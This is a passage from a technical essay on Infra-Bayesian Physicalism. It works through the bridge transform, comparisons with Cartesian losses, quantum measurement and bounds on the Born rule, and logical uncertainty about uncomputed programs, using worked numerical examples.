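where the sum runs over Q(π), the destinies related to π. If the sum is exactly 1 for every policy, m is a polydistribution. The rule that restricts m to Q(π) is called a polycontribution kernel.

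When Q is the relation of consistency, the polydistributions describe exactly the ordinary environments. In the example, a policy that opens with a can combine either action after 0 with either action after 1, and in every case the weights of the two destinies consistent with it must add up to 1. The destinies "a, 0, a" and "a, 0, b" must therefore have the same weight, so the chance of seeing 0 cannot depend on what the agent does next. It also cannot depend on what the agent would have done after a different observation, because each weight depends only on the destiny.

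An agent may also be unsure which environment it faces. Kosoy and Appel define a law as a rule W that gives each policy an ultradistribution over destinies. A law is causal if it comes from a set of polycontribution kernels, where W(π) contains the distribution that each kernel gives for π and all mixtures of these distributions. For example, if the probability of 0 can be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, there is one kernel for each value, and the policy above has a worst-case loss of 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48.

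### What the transform finds

Proposition 4.1 computes the bridge transform for any hypothesis of this kind. Let Q⁻¹(d) be the set of policies consistent with a destiny d. For a causal law W, each distribution over policies gives one contribution to the transform of Θ, in which W produces a destiny d and α = Q⁻¹(d). The transform consists of these contributions and every contribution that lies below one of them because it has less mass or smaller sets α.

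For the destiny "a, 0, a", α is therefore the set of 8 policies that start with action a and take it again after observing 0. An earlier section had the same set, but there it relied on the assumption that nothing else in the world depends on the agent's program. Here the set follows from the hypothesis, by the proposition.

One half of the proof uses the limit on the size of α. A policy that could never produce d cannot belong to α, so α is at most Q⁻¹(d). The other half shows that the full set Q⁻¹(d) satisfies the definition's second condition, which replaces one computational universe by another and deletes the mass that leaves α. For example, the policy above has mass ½ on "a, 0, a" and ½ on "a, 1, b". Replacing it by the policy that always does a deletes the mass on "a, 1, b", because the new policy never produces that destiny. Θ contains the remaining mass of ½ on "a, 0, a", since the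 environment gives that destiny a probability of ½ when the agent always does a.

The argument works for any two policies because the probabilities under both come from the same m. The mass that survives is m restricted to the destinies consistent with both policies, and this never exceeds m restricted to the destinies consistent with the new policy.

### The losses agree

Corollary 4.3 gives the result of the test. It has two conditions:

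1. W is a causal law.
2. Whenever W considers a destiny possible under a policy, the relation C accepts the two together. In other words, anything the agent's computer returns about its program is true.

The physicalist loss of a policy π, computed with the fair counterfactual and the selfish loss Lphys, then equals the worst-case expected Cartesian loss under W(π).

In the coin example, the agent leads one full life whichever way the coin falls, so Lphys equals the Cartesian loss of that life, which is 0.2 for "a, 0, a" and 0.6 for "a, 1, b". If we suppose that the agent follows the policy, the only universes left are those in which it opens with a, then does a after 0 and b after 1. Each result of the coin has probability ½, so the expected loss is 0.4, as required. Members of the transform with smaller sets α do not change this, because Lphys never rises when α shrinks.

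Kosoy's general proof shows that the physicalist loss equals the Cartesian loss. It is at least the Cartesian loss because π itself is one of the universes that survive the supposition. It is at most the Cartesian loss because any other surviving policy keeps mass only on destinies that π would also produce, with the same weights, and missing mass adds no loss, so the worst case gets no worse.

Under the two conditions, the computer can only repeat responses that the agent has already given. R contains only the agent's own responses, so the computer can only run the agent. If the agent opened with a and the computer then reported what the agent would have done after b0, the observation would depend on an instruction that the destiny never reaches, which a causal law rules out.

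The test does not help choose between the two definitions of a counterfactual. The naive definition also gives 0.4, because nobody in a Cartesian environment starts copies with false memories.

The conservative transform passes the same test for a wider range of losses. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* does not include this check, but it follows from Proposition 4.1. Every maximal member of the liberal transform pairs a destiny with the full set Q⁻¹(d), and the later steps of the conservative transform change y without changing α or the destiny. Each destiny therefore appears as one complete life. A selfish loss that averages over copies has only one copy to average, so it also gives the Cartesian answer.

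### Equal losses and the speed of learning

The agreement extends from single hypotheses to whole priors. Suppose an IBP agent's prior contains only translated environments Wᵢ, with weights ζ(i). The loss of a policy is the weighted sum of its losses under each hypothesis, so it equals

Σᵢ ζ(i) Wᵢ(π; L),

where Wᵢ(π; L) is the worst-case expected Cartesian loss. A Cartesian agent with the same weights minimises the same sum. The two agents rank all policies alike, so they learn equally fast and make the same mistakes. The hypothesis that physics changes under the towel, for example, keeps its full weight when translated.

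So the test provides no evidence that physicalist agents learn faster. Any advantage must come from hypotheses that are not translations and from their prior weights. This fits Kosoy's remark on AXRP that the move to physicalism mostly gives something "similar to having a better prior". A capable physicalist agent with a simplicity prior gives translations very little weight anyway, for the reason given in the comparison with Solomonoff's prior.

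The test is also easier than a realistic one because the physical state is already a record of the agent's life, so the transform does not have to pick out the agent from fields or particles.

### Adding a computer

The more interesting case is an agent that can also run programs unrelated to itself. Kosoy calls this setting Turing reinforcement learning. It combines an infra-Bayesian agent with a computer "that you can play with", and she told Filan that it was the starting point for physicalism.

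A computational universe now has two parts, a policy and an assignment z of outputs to the other programs. A Turing environment gives, for each policy, a joint distribution over destinies and z. Suppose there is one other program r, with output 0 or 1, and the agent thinks the output is 1 with probability 0.3. Opening with a runs r and shows the result, while opening with b shows a fair coin. A single measure again covers all the policies, now with a weight for each pair of a destiny and an output:

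| Destiny begins with | r outputs 0 | r outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a, 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| a, 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| b, 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| b, 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Each entry is the weight of each of the two destinies that begin that way. A policy that opens with a keeps one destiny from each of the first two rows, and a policy that opens with b keeps one from each of the last two. In both cases, the weights of the kept destinies add up to 1.

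The measure has to meet an extra requirement:

Σ over z of [max over π of Σ m(d, z)] ≤ 1,

where the inner sum runs over the destinies consistent with π. Here the maxima are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to exactly 1. Since every policy's own total is also 1, every policy must reach the maximum for each z. The agent's belief about r is therefore the same whatever policy it follows, as it should be for a fact of arithmetic.

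Proposition 4.2 splits such an environment into a belief μ about z and, for each z, an ordinary environment. In the example, μ is (0.7, 0.3). The split is not quite unique, because contributions allow a constant factor to move from one part to the other, but this doesn't change the resulting hypothesis. The hypothesis draws z from μ, leaves the policy completely uncertain, and then uses the environment for that z to produce a destiny.

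This construction assumes that the other programs are not entangled with the agent. The agent's actual policy may vary with z, but every policy is available for every value of z. A program that forecasts the weather satisfies the assumption, but one that simulates a market in which a copy of the agent trades does not, because its output depends on what the agent would do. Kosoy and Appel need the assumption because the two theories treat such a program differently. A Cartesian agent sees the simulated trades only as data on a screen, while an IBP agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulation.

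A Turing law is a set of Turing environments, combined in the same way as for causal laws. Proposition 4.3 shows that joining a mixture of two environments to the uncertainty over policies yields nothing outside the mixture of the results of joining each one separately. It therefore makes no difference whether the hypothesis is built from every environment compatible with the law or from a smaller set whose mixtures include them all.

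For Turing laws, the transform has no exact formula like the one in Proposition 4.1, but Proposition 4.4 gives upper and lower bounds on it. The example has 2 × 32 = 64 computational universes. Take the destiny "a, 1, b" with r outputting 1.

- Under one bound, the physical world reveals everything about z, and α contains the 8 policies consistent with the destiny, all with r outputting 1.
- Under the other, it reveals nothing about z, and α contains the same 8 policies with either output, which makes 16 universes.

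The hypothesis determines how much the world reveals about r, but both bounds contain the same 8 policies. The selfish loss and the fair counterfactual use only the policy part of α, so both bounds give the same expected loss, and the transform must give it too. This implies Corollary 4.5, which states that if the computer's answers always agree with z and the policy, the physicalist loss of every policy equals its Cartesian loss under the Turing law. For the policy that opens with a, then does a after 0 and b after 1, both losses are 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32.

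### An environment that runs the agent

The match fails for some environments that simulate the agent in situations that never happen. Kosoy and Appel mention laws they call pseudocausal, in which events can depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that did not arise. Cartesian infra-Bayesianism can handle many such problems, so it provides an answer to compare with.

The disagreement arises in the following invented environment. After the agent takes *a* as its first action, the environment tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the environment shows 0. If it lands heads, the environment runs a copy of the agent on the history *a*0, then shows 1 if the copy does *a* and 0 if it does *b*.

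The destiny "a, 1, b" now has probability ½ under a policy that would do a after 0, and probability 0 under a policy that would do b after 0, although both policies are consistent with it. No single measure over destinies can give both probabilities, so Proposition 4.1 does not apply. Seeing a 1 shows that the agent would do a after 0, so α shrinks from 8 policies to 4, all of which do a after 0. This makes "a, 0, a" an experienced history, with a loss of 0.2. Lphys is the loss of the best-off copy, which is now the simulated one.

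| After opening with a, the policy does | Cartesian loss | Physicalist loss |
|---|---|---|
| a after 0, b after 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| a after 0, a after 1 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| b after 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The difference affects decisions. The physicalist agent does not care what it does after seeing 1, because a better-off copy of it already exists. The two theories also rank the last two policies in opposite orders.

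The Cartesian numbers are not obviously the right ones. The environment did run the agent's code through an opening move, an observation of 0 and a second action, and the transform correctly detects this. The disagreement is about whether that run counts as part of the agent's life. Someone who thinks a simulated experience is as real as any other should accept the physicalist column, though perhaps not the rule that only the best-off copy matters.

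Kosoy and Appel suggest two ways to restore the match, neither of which they worked out in 2021. The first relies on the monotonicity principle. If the environment stops each simulation before the copy's life is complete, the copy counts as having the worst possible future. Suppose the agent's life had one more step, and the simulator switched the copy off after "a, 0, a". If some continuation of that history has a loss of 1, the copy contributes a loss of 1, and the minimum is the real life's loss. This works only if each interrupted life could still have gone at least as badly as the real one. If every continuation of "a, 0, a" had a loss of at most 0.3, the copy would contribute at most 0.3, and a real life with a loss of 0.6 would not affect the minimum. The argument also requires a loss that depends only on the best-off copy, so it does not apply to an agent that averages over its copies.

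The second suggestion is to change the loss so that it counts only copies in "baseline reality". The designer could apply the recipe for unobserved states to a program for the world containing the coin and the screen, and score the agent's life only as it appears there. The simulated copy would then add nothing to the loss, and the physicalist loss should match the Cartesian one. But the agent would no longer be selfish in IBP's sense, since its loss would refer to a particular world and not just to its own code. The designer would also have to specify what counts as baseline reality, whereas a Cartesian agent's input channel settles this without any description.

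## Testing the theory on quantum measurement

In a translated Cartesian environment, the physical state is a record of the agent's actions and observations. Quantum theory is a harder test because it does not supply an obvious set Φ of physical states. It describes a system by a state vector, which has length 1 and belongs to a space that may have many dimensions. An observable is anything someone could measure, such as a particle's position. Each possible result corresponds to a part of the space, and under the Born rule, the result's probability is the squared length of the vector's component in that part. The rule covers one observable at a time, and the theory gives no joint distribution for pairs such as position and momentum, which nobody can measure together.

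Two simple choices of Φ fail. The first is to let the state vector itself be the physical state. Any change in how the agent would respond to a result, however improbable, changes the vector slightly. The bridge transform would then imply that the universe certainly runs the agent on every possible result. This reproduces a familiar difficulty of the many-worlds interpretation, in which every result of a measurement occurs in its own branch and it is unclear why an observer should expect the probable ones. The second is to let Φ record the results of one favoured observable, as the de Broglie–Bohm theory does with positions. The answer would then depend on which observable we favoured.

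Gergely, who posts as Yegreg, published *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* in 2024. The work uses all observables at once. It began with a question from Kosoy, who also contributed several of the main ideas.

### The agent, its memory and its environment

The model has two parts, an environment with its own state vector and an agent that consists of a policy and an initially blank memory tape. At each step the agent measures a fixed observable of the environment, and the tape records the result together with the action that the policy prescribes. The action then changes the environment in a fixed way. Every step is unitary, meaning it is reversible and keeps the state vector's length at 1. Measurement therefore correlates the tape with the environment without causing a collapse.

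The programs in R output the agent's responses, so a computational universe is a policy. The agent has total uncertainty about which policy it follows. For each policy, the physical state lists a result for every observable of the agent and environment together, at every time. The Born rule fixes the probabilities for each observable separately.

The hypothesis allows any joint distribution that agrees with all of these separate probabilities, a construction called the free product. For example, if two observables each give 0 or 1 with probability ½, the probability that both give 1 can be anything from 0 to ½. Kosoy considers this natural, because quantum theory has no joint distribution for observables that cannot be measured together. Quantum theory does have a joint distribution for observables that can be measured together, such as the positions of two particles. The free product drops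 it, but nothing is lost, because measuring both positions at once is itself an observable in the list.

The framework needs a finite Φ, but there are infinitely many observables. The post therefore applies the bridge transform to each finite set of observables, discards the physical state, and keeps only the contributions that appear for every such set. Adding observables can only narrow the result, because under the 2021 transform a more detailed Φ never allows a contribution that a less detailed one rules out.

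### Two copies from one measurement

The Copenhagen interpretation says that a measurement collapses the state vector onto the part that matches the result, and it gives a probability for every history that the agent might record. IBP does not give exactly the same probabilities, and under IBP more than one copy of the agent can exist. A single measurement of a qubit, a system with two basic states 0 and 1, shows both points.

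Suppose that the qubit is equally likely to give 0 or 1, and that the agent measures it once and then does a or b. The agent has four possible policies, such as ab, which means doing a after seeing 0 and b after seeing 1. Let |0a⟩ be the state in which the qubit is 0 and the tape records "0, a", and define the other states similarly. The policy aa leaves the universe in the state (|0a⟩ + |1a⟩)/√2, the policy ab leaves it in (|0a⟩ + |1b⟩)/√2, and the other two policies follow the same pattern.

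If Φ contained only readings of the tape, IBP would agree with Copenhagen. Under either aa or ba, the tape reads "1, a" with probability ½, and the other readings differ. The upper probability that no copy sees 0 is therefore ½, the same as the Copenhagen probability of not seeing 0.

An added measurement of the qubit and the tape together checks whether their joint state matches the state aa produces, the state bb produces, or neither. The probabilities are as follows.

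| Result | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches aa | 1 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Matches bb | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |

Suppose the agent follows aa. If no copy sees 0, the set α must contain ba or bb, the policies that respond differently to 0. The result under aa is always "matches aa", so all the mass is in the first row. The function that sends every universe to ba limits the mass on sets containing ba to ¼, and the corresponding function for bb limits the mass on sets containing bb to 0. The upper probability that no copy sees 0 is therefore at most ¼, compared with ½ under Copenhagen. Other measurements lower it further, to 1 − √3/2, or about 0.13.

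The same table shows that the second guess is wrong. Both copies exist exactly when aa is the only policy in α. Sets that contain another policy have a total mass of at most ¼ + ¼ + 0 = ½, so with probability at least ½ the universe contains both a copy that sees 0 and a copy that sees 1.

The difference comes from interference. A tape reading separates the two branches and so loses any information that depends on both. The joint measurement is sensitive to how the branches combine, so it reveals more about the agent's policy. The post reports, without proof, that the first guess seems to become true in the limit of many possible actions. With more actions, α can vary over more alternative policies, so the constraints on each one matter less.

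### How far the Born rule survives

Theorem 4.19 replaces the exact match with bounds. Take any event, meaning a set of complete histories, and let p be its Copenhagen probability. Let U be the upper probability that no copy of the agent has any of those histories. Then

1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ U ≤ 1 − p.

| Copenhagen probability p | Lowest possible U | Highest possible U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.986 | 0.9999 |
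| 0.01 | 0.859 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The upper bound comes from reading the tape alone, as in the qubit example. This half is easier because a tape reading is much like the destiny in a translated Cartesian environment.

The lower bound is the main test, because measuring more observables might have revealed more of the agent's policy, until all the branches were certain to exist. The proof compares the agent's policy with a second one that departs from it only once the event is certain to happen. The two resulting state vectors share the component in which the event does not happen, which has squared length 1 − p. Their remaining components are orthogonal, because the tape records different actions, so the inner product of the two vectors is 1 − p. By a standard result, no measurement can then produce two distributions whose total variation distance exceeds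 √(1 − (1 − p)²), which equals √(p(2 − p)). The rest of the probability is compatible with both policies, whatever is measured, so α can contain both.

Suppose the agent measures 100 fresh qubits, each equally likely to give 0 or 1. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the probability of at least 75 zeros is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. In the many-worlds picture, branches with records of at least 75 zeros certainly exist. Under IBP, the upper probability that no copy has such a record is at least 0.99925.

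The guarantee is weaker than the Born rule. For small p the bound is roughly √(2p), so IBP may still have to accept a probability of up to 0.00075 that there is a copy with at least 75 zeros, more than 2,000 times the Born probability. But the probability of a misleading record shrinks exponentially as the number of measurements grows, and so does its square root, so long experiments favour the Born rule under the weaker bound too.

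The theorem is also one-sided. The upper probability that some copy has a given history is always 1, however improbable the history, because the 2021 transform never rules out that a program runs. In a comment on the post, Kosoy summarised the result as showing that only some branches exist, according to a well-defined probability distribution. The theorem establishes the weaker claim that the agent is free to believe that the improbable copies do not exist.

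### When the losses agree

Suppose the agent measures one qubit, as before, and has a loss of 0 if it sees 0 and 1 if it sees 1. The expected loss under Copenhagen is ½. The selfish loss in IBP counts only the best-off copy of the agent, so it is 1 only if no copy sees 0, and the expected loss is about 0.13 for every policy. Measuring is therefore worse than a certain loss of 0.3 under Copenhagen, but better under IBP. The IBP agent's greater optimism about this gamble gives anyone who already distrusts the rule about the best-off copy another reason to distrust it.

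The difference in loss per step between IBP and Copenhagen can become negligible over many steps. Theorem 4.26 concerns an agent that incurs a loss at every step and whose observations completely determine the environment's state. Such an environment is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the current one and the action. If this process is communicating, meaning that from any observation the agent has some way of reaching any other with positive probability, then the lowest total losses under IBP and Copenhagen differ by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps. A policy that is optimal under one theory is also close to optimal, per step, under the other.

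The condition matters because an agent that can always get back to a good state can gain or lose only a bounded amount from any one result. Under Copenhagen, a total loss far below the optimum is then extremely improbable for every policy. By Theorem 4.19, in the worst case no copy of the agent gets a loss that low, so the best-off copy does not do much better than the average.

The condition fails if no action affects the qubit, because every later measurement repeats the first result. It holds if one action rotates the qubit's state by 45 degrees, since the next measurement can then give either result. This setting has no one-way traps, because repeating a reversible step eventually brings a finite system almost back to where it started. The condition therefore fails only when the environment splits into separate parts and the first observation selects one of them. According to the post,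 the optimal policies still agree within each part, but IBP typically gives more weight to the parts with lower losses.

### Many worlds, with a use for probabilities

The result is a kind of many-worlds interpretation, since several copies of the agent can exist at once and no collapse occurs. Unlike the standard version, it has a rule for turning the Born probabilities into beliefs about which experiences exist, and then into the expected loss of each policy. Kosoy argues that Copenhagen gives probabilities for what an agent observes, but no expected loss for an agent that cares about unobserved things. Many-worlds, on Kosoy's account, does describe unobserved things but has no agreed rule for expecting one branch over another.

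IBP assumes the Born rule for every observable and does not explain where the rule comes from. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll, 2014) takes up that question for many-worlds. It considers an observer whose branch has split off but who has not yet seen the result, and argues against the view that all branches are then equally probable. IBP's agreement with the Born rule is evidence that the bridge transform preserves the probabilities it receives, not a derivation of them. Readers who already accept squared amplitudes as branch weights will find less here that is new.

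The theory is more useful in situations where collapse leads to conflicting advice, such as Wigner's friend, a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle, getting 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then chooses an action. Wigner waits outside and measures the whole laboratory. Suppose the friend takes the same action, a, whatever she sees. The laboratory is then in the state (|0a⟩ + |1a⟩)/√2, which Wigner's measurement can detect with certainty. If the friend believes that her own observation collapsed the state, she expects Wigner to detect it only half the time.

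This affects what she should do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she wants to minimise a loss that depends only on what Wigner sees:

- 0 if he finds the state (|0a⟩ + |1a⟩)/√2;
- 10 if he finds (|0a⟩ − |1a⟩)/√2;
- 1 if he finds either of the corresponding states for b.

If Wigner believes in collapse, her expected loss is 5 if she always does *a* and 1 if she always does *b*, so she does *b*. Without collapse, always doing *a* has a loss of 0. In IBP, a copy of Wigner is certain to see the first state if she always does *a*, so she should do *a*.

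Kosoy expects IBP agents to have consistent expectations in all such cases, but only this example has been worked out. A commenter objected that Copenhagen is also consistent if we treat it purely as a tool for prediction, because Wigner and his friend disagree only about when the collapse happened, not about anything either of them measures. That seems right about the observations, but the friend still has to choose an action, and her choice depends on which account of the laboratory she uses.

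### What the model leaves out

The model assumes much of what IBP is supposed to find. It divides the universe into an agent and an environment, and it stipulates how the policy affects the state vector. A realistic hypothesis would start from a theory of quantum fields in which nothing is marked as the agent. Its Γ would include programs that calculate quantities in that theory, and the influence of the agent's code on the world would follow from an account of how the agent came to exist. The post calls such an account a "theory of origin" and says that nobody has formalised the notion. The model therefore tests whether the bridge transform can handle quantum probabilities, but not whether it can find an agent in a theory of quantum fields.

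The model also has a finite time horizon, which the post treats as a technical convenience. Theorem 4.19 concerns complete histories, but the same bounds hold for partial ones. Under Copenhagen, seeing 0 first has the same probability as having some complete history that begins with 0. Under IBP, however, the upper probability that no copy has any complete history beginning with 0 can be higher than the upper probability that no copy sees 0 first. The later experiences can be missing more easily because α only has to leave open one of the agent's later responses. The post loosely describes this as branches "disappearing". A copy can be certain to exist at one step while no continuation of it is certain to exist at the next, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that IBP describes the lives of observers.

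The proofs rely on the monotonicity principle and on the 2021 transform's consistency when detail is added, which the conservative transform lacks. Kosoy has said that the results need rechecking for the newer version. Some should still hold. A loss for not existing obeys the principle, so for any finite set of observables both transforms give the same upper probability that no copy has an experience. The upper probability that a copy does have it is harder to settle. Under the conservative transform this need not be 1, so an agent might be able to conclude that an improbable branch does not exist. But adding an observable could then raise this probability as well as lower it, and nobody has shown that it converges as the list of observables grows.

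## Reasoning about computations that have not been run

The agent in the quantum model has total uncertainty about its own policy, although its source code determines that policy. Uncertainty about a mathematically determined fact is called logical uncertainty. Another example is uncertainty about the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π, which nobody has computed, although it follows from the definition of π. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent such uncertainty, because its rules give probability 1 to everything that follows from what the agent knows.

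On AXRP, Kosoy said that physicalism adds nothing to the treatment of logical uncertainty as such, and that Turing reinforcement learning can already represent it.

### How much doubt the transform needs

Suppose R contains a single program, which computes a distant digit of π. Γ then has ten computational universes, nine of them false. A natural belief on Γ gives each digit a probability of 0.1, but this belief does not work with the bridge transform.

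Even if nothing in the physical world depends on the digit, a single distribution makes the program appear to run, as with the lamp. The upper probability that nothing depends on the digit equals the smallest upper probability that the belief gives to any digit, which is 0.1. For a program with a million equally likely outputs, it would be one in a million. The more outputs the agent spread its probability evenly over, the more confidently it would conclude that the universe runs the program. Total uncertainty avoids this absurd result because it gives every digit an upper probability of 1.

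Rolling a ten-sided die does not cause this problem. The result is part of the physical state, which the test never changes, so a hypothesis can give each face a probability of 0.1.

Kosoy later stated how doubt about a program and the running of the program have to fit together. Her notes on learning split a hypothesis into a belief Ψ about the outputs of programs and a rule ξ, which gives a belief about α for each computational universe y. The two are coherent if they meet three conditions:

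1. ξ(y) puts mass only on sets α that contain y.
2. If ξ(y) allows some mass on sets that also contain y′, then ξ(y′) allows the same mass on those sets.
3. Take y from Ψ and α from ξ(y), replace y by s(y) for any function s from Γ to Γ, and delete the mass for which s(y) is not in α. The result belongs to Ψ.

If ξ is coherent and Ψ is not, there is exactly one smallest coherent belief that contains Ψ. A designer can therefore start with a probability of 0.1 for each digit and enlarge the belief until it fits. The result depends on the probability p that the physical world reveals the digit:

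| p | Lower probability that the digit is 7 | Upper probability that the digit is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In general, the probability lies between p/10 and 1 − 9p/10. The estimate of one in ten holds only to the extent that something in the world depends on the digit.

Total uncertainty about uncomputed digits need not make the agent turn down good bets, because somebody has to compute the digit to settle the bet. Suppose somebody offers the agent odds of 20 to 1 that the digit is 7. A mathematician would accept, since a stake of 1 has an expected gain of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. Under total uncertainty, the agent would refuse, because the worst case is losing the stake. But in a hypothesis where somebody computes the digit, p is 1 and the agent can use the mathematician's estimate. Total uncertainty remains only for digits that nobody ever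 computes, and bets on those never pay out.

### Knowing part of a result

The hypotheses in the 2025 revision of the framework require an agent that is certain of a computation's output to also believe that the physical world determines that output. This rule still allows the agent to know something about a result without running the full computation.

The product 7,919 × 6,997 ends in 3, because 9 × 7 = 63, and has eight digits, because it is a little below 8,000 × 7,000. These two facts leave 9,000,000 candidates. Casting out nines, a check that uses only the sums of the digits, cuts these to 1,000,000. If nobody does the multiplication and nothing else in the world depends on its result, α contains a universe for each remaining candidate, so the last digit is manifest but the full product is not.

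This distinction matters to an agent that wants some programs not to run. AI safety writers use "mindcrime" for harm done to simulated people, for example when an AI predicts how a person would react to an injury by simulating that person in full. With the conservative transform, an agent that assigns a high loss to such a simulation has a reason to use rough estimates instead. It could conclude that the injury would hurt without working out the detailed output of the program that represents the person.

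The protection depends on how the designer describes the program. Suppose its only output is "yes" or "no", depending on whether the person would cry out. A confident guess from general medical knowledge settles that output, so the program counts as realized even though nobody has simulated the person. The loss therefore has to refer to outputs detailed enough that only something like a full simulation could settle them.

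### Universes that contradict mathematics

The true product is 55,409,243, so all but one of the million universes that remain for the agent are false. Kosoy calls these false universes "counterpossible". The agent needs some of them in order to choose, so it should not delete them all as soon as possible.

Suppose the agent's code in fact starts with action a. A universe in which it starts with b then contradicts mathematics, just as a universe in which 7 × 9 is 64 does. If the hypothesis excluded universes in which the code starts with b, every policy that starts with b would look perfect, because missing mass adds no loss. Kosoy calls this spurious perfection "Nirvana". To compare policies properly, the agent has to treat as possible many universes in which its code behaves differently from how it actually behaves.

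Classical logic is little help with suppositions of this kind, because everything follows from a contradiction. Γ avoids this problem because it contains no rules of inference. A computational universe is a list of outputs, and a supposition about one output affects another only if the hypothesis links the two.

Filan asked about a harder case on AXRP, in which the agent has already proved a statement and wants to suppose it is false. Kosoy answered that the agent can do this the same way it supposes a policy. But this works only while the agent's belief still allows the supposed output. An agent can ask what would follow if its code did b, provided it has kept its own behaviour open. If its hypothesis already fixes 7 × 9 as 63, it has nothing to evaluate when it supposes 64.

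A reader of the earlier work on infra-Bayesianism objected that the theory does not "respect logic" as some decision problems require. In IBP, a proof affects the agent's suppositions only if a hypothesis reflects it. A prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier illustrates this when the opponent runs different code that provably makes the same choice as the agent.

- If the hypothesis excludes universes in which the two programs differ, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates.
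- If the hypothesis leaves the opponent's output open, cooperating yields 0 in the worst case and defecting yields 1, so the agent defects.

The objection is therefore partly fair, because the definitions do not add the link automatically. The agent has to give weight to a hypothesis that contains it.

### A prior with two oracles

Kosoy and Appel had not defined a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses, but Kosoy has since sketched one for the rule ξ, modelled on Solomonoff's prior. Each hypothesis is a program M that can consult two oracles, devices that return the output of any program on request. The first oracle answers according to y, the computational universe that the hypothesis treats as true, and the second answers according to another universe, y′. M has to decide whether y′ belongs to α, the set of universes that the physical world leaves indistinguishable from y.

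M also reads two tapes of bits. The bits on one are random in the ordinary sense, while those on the other are "ambiguous", meaning they have no assigned probabilities, and supply the Knightian uncertainty. The one restriction on M is that it may answer "no" only if the two oracles have given different answers to at least one of its queries.

A short M is enough for the lamp that displays a program's output with probability 0.6. With probability 0.6, M queries both oracles about the program and answers "yes" if they agree and "no" if they differ. With probability 0.4, it answers "yes" without a query. In the first case α contains the universes that agree with y about the program, and in the second it contains all of Γ. For a cellular automaton, M could step through the grid, query both oracles about each cell's next colour, and answer "no" at the first difference.

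M can answer "yes" even when it finds a difference. If the oracles return the digits 3 and 5, an M that compares only parity answers "yes" because both are odd. This matches the behavior of the light, which comes on for either digit.

The restriction guarantees the first condition for coherence, because the oracles never differ when y′ is the same as y, so y always belongs to α. It does not guarantee the second. For example, M could always answer "yes" when the first oracle returns 0 for a particular program, and compare the two oracles when it returns 1. This M would describe a world that reveals an output of 1 but hides an output of 0. No such world can exist, because the absence of any sign of a 1 would reveal the 0.

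Kosoy notes that every ξ that meets the first condition has a unique smallest coherent extension. In this example, the extension allows α = {0, 1} also when the output is 1, so the agent no longer assumes that the world would reveal a 1.

In this prior, M maps y directly to α, without the physical states Φ, so the earlier doubt about whether physical theories stay short without Φ applies to it. The sketch also assumes that every hypothesis splits into a belief about outputs and a rule for α. Kosoy leaves open whether the theory should relax that assumption.

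### Infinitely many programs

The definitions so far require a finite R, but an oracle that answers questions about any program suggests an infinite one. With infinitely many programs, Γ is infinite too, and the bridge transform can no longer test every function from Γ to Γ, so its definition must specify which functions to test.

Topology, the mathematics of closeness and continuity, seems to offer an answer, but Kosoy found that it led to problems. In this approach, two computational universes are close if they agree on a long initial stretch of the list of programs. A function from Γ to Γ is continuous if each output in the result depends on only finitely many outputs in the original. Kosoy at first expected topology to be enough and Γ to be any space in a broad class, the compact Polish spaces. After finding the problems, she introduced a richer structure, which she calls a profinite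 field space.

A profinite field space is a family of finite sets, here one set of possible outputs for each program. The permitted functions have to meet two requirements:

1. Each output in the result depends on only finitely many outputs in the original.
2. Each output in the original affects only finitely many outputs in the result.

Continuity guarantees the first requirement but not the second. For example, suppose every program outputs 0 or 1, and a function keeps the first program's output but flips all the others whenever the first is 1. This function is continuous, and applying it twice restores the original list, so the scrambled list is topologically as good a description of Γ as the original. But changing the first program's output changes infinitely many other entries in the scrambled list. A transform that depended only on topology could not distinguish the two lists.

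The word "field" comes from a comparison with physics, where a field has a value at every place. Kosoy points out that a probability distribution on such a space can be a Markov random field, in which each value depends directly on only finitely many neighbours. The permitted functions preserve this property, but the scrambling function can destroy it. For example, if every program independently outputs 1 with probability 0.1, after scrambling the first output influences all the others, and no finite group of neighbours accounts for the influence.

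When R is finite, every function meets both requirements and so is permitted, as in the 2021 definition. The earlier objection that arbitrary functions ignore the division of Γ into programs still applies to the finite theory. The infinite theory partly accounts for that division, though less than a rule that changed each program separately would.

### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed the best-known theory of logical uncertainty, logical induction, in 2016. It treats beliefs about mathematics as market prices. A statement such as "the 10³⁰th digit of π is 7" has a price between 0 and 1, which changes as a theorem prover works through its list of proofs. The theory requires that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the digits of π look random to every efficient strategy, the price of each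 possible value of a distant digit settles near 0.1, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting as the prover reached one digit after another.

That is a theorem about beliefs, and IBP has no equivalent. What IBP has, and a market in statements lacks, is a rule that connects a mathematical fact to the physical world, so that an agent can tell where its own code runs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview of Kosoy's research programme, explains why she did not build on logical induction. It gives four reasons:

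- Logical induction guarantees something about beliefs, whereas Kosoy wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals in the world.
- Its guarantees hold only in the limit, without useful rates. It learns from a fixed sequence of theorems instead of choosing which programs to run, which the overview considers hopelessly inefficient.
- It pays no attention to how much computation it uses.
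- It does not use what it has learned to improve its own way of learning.

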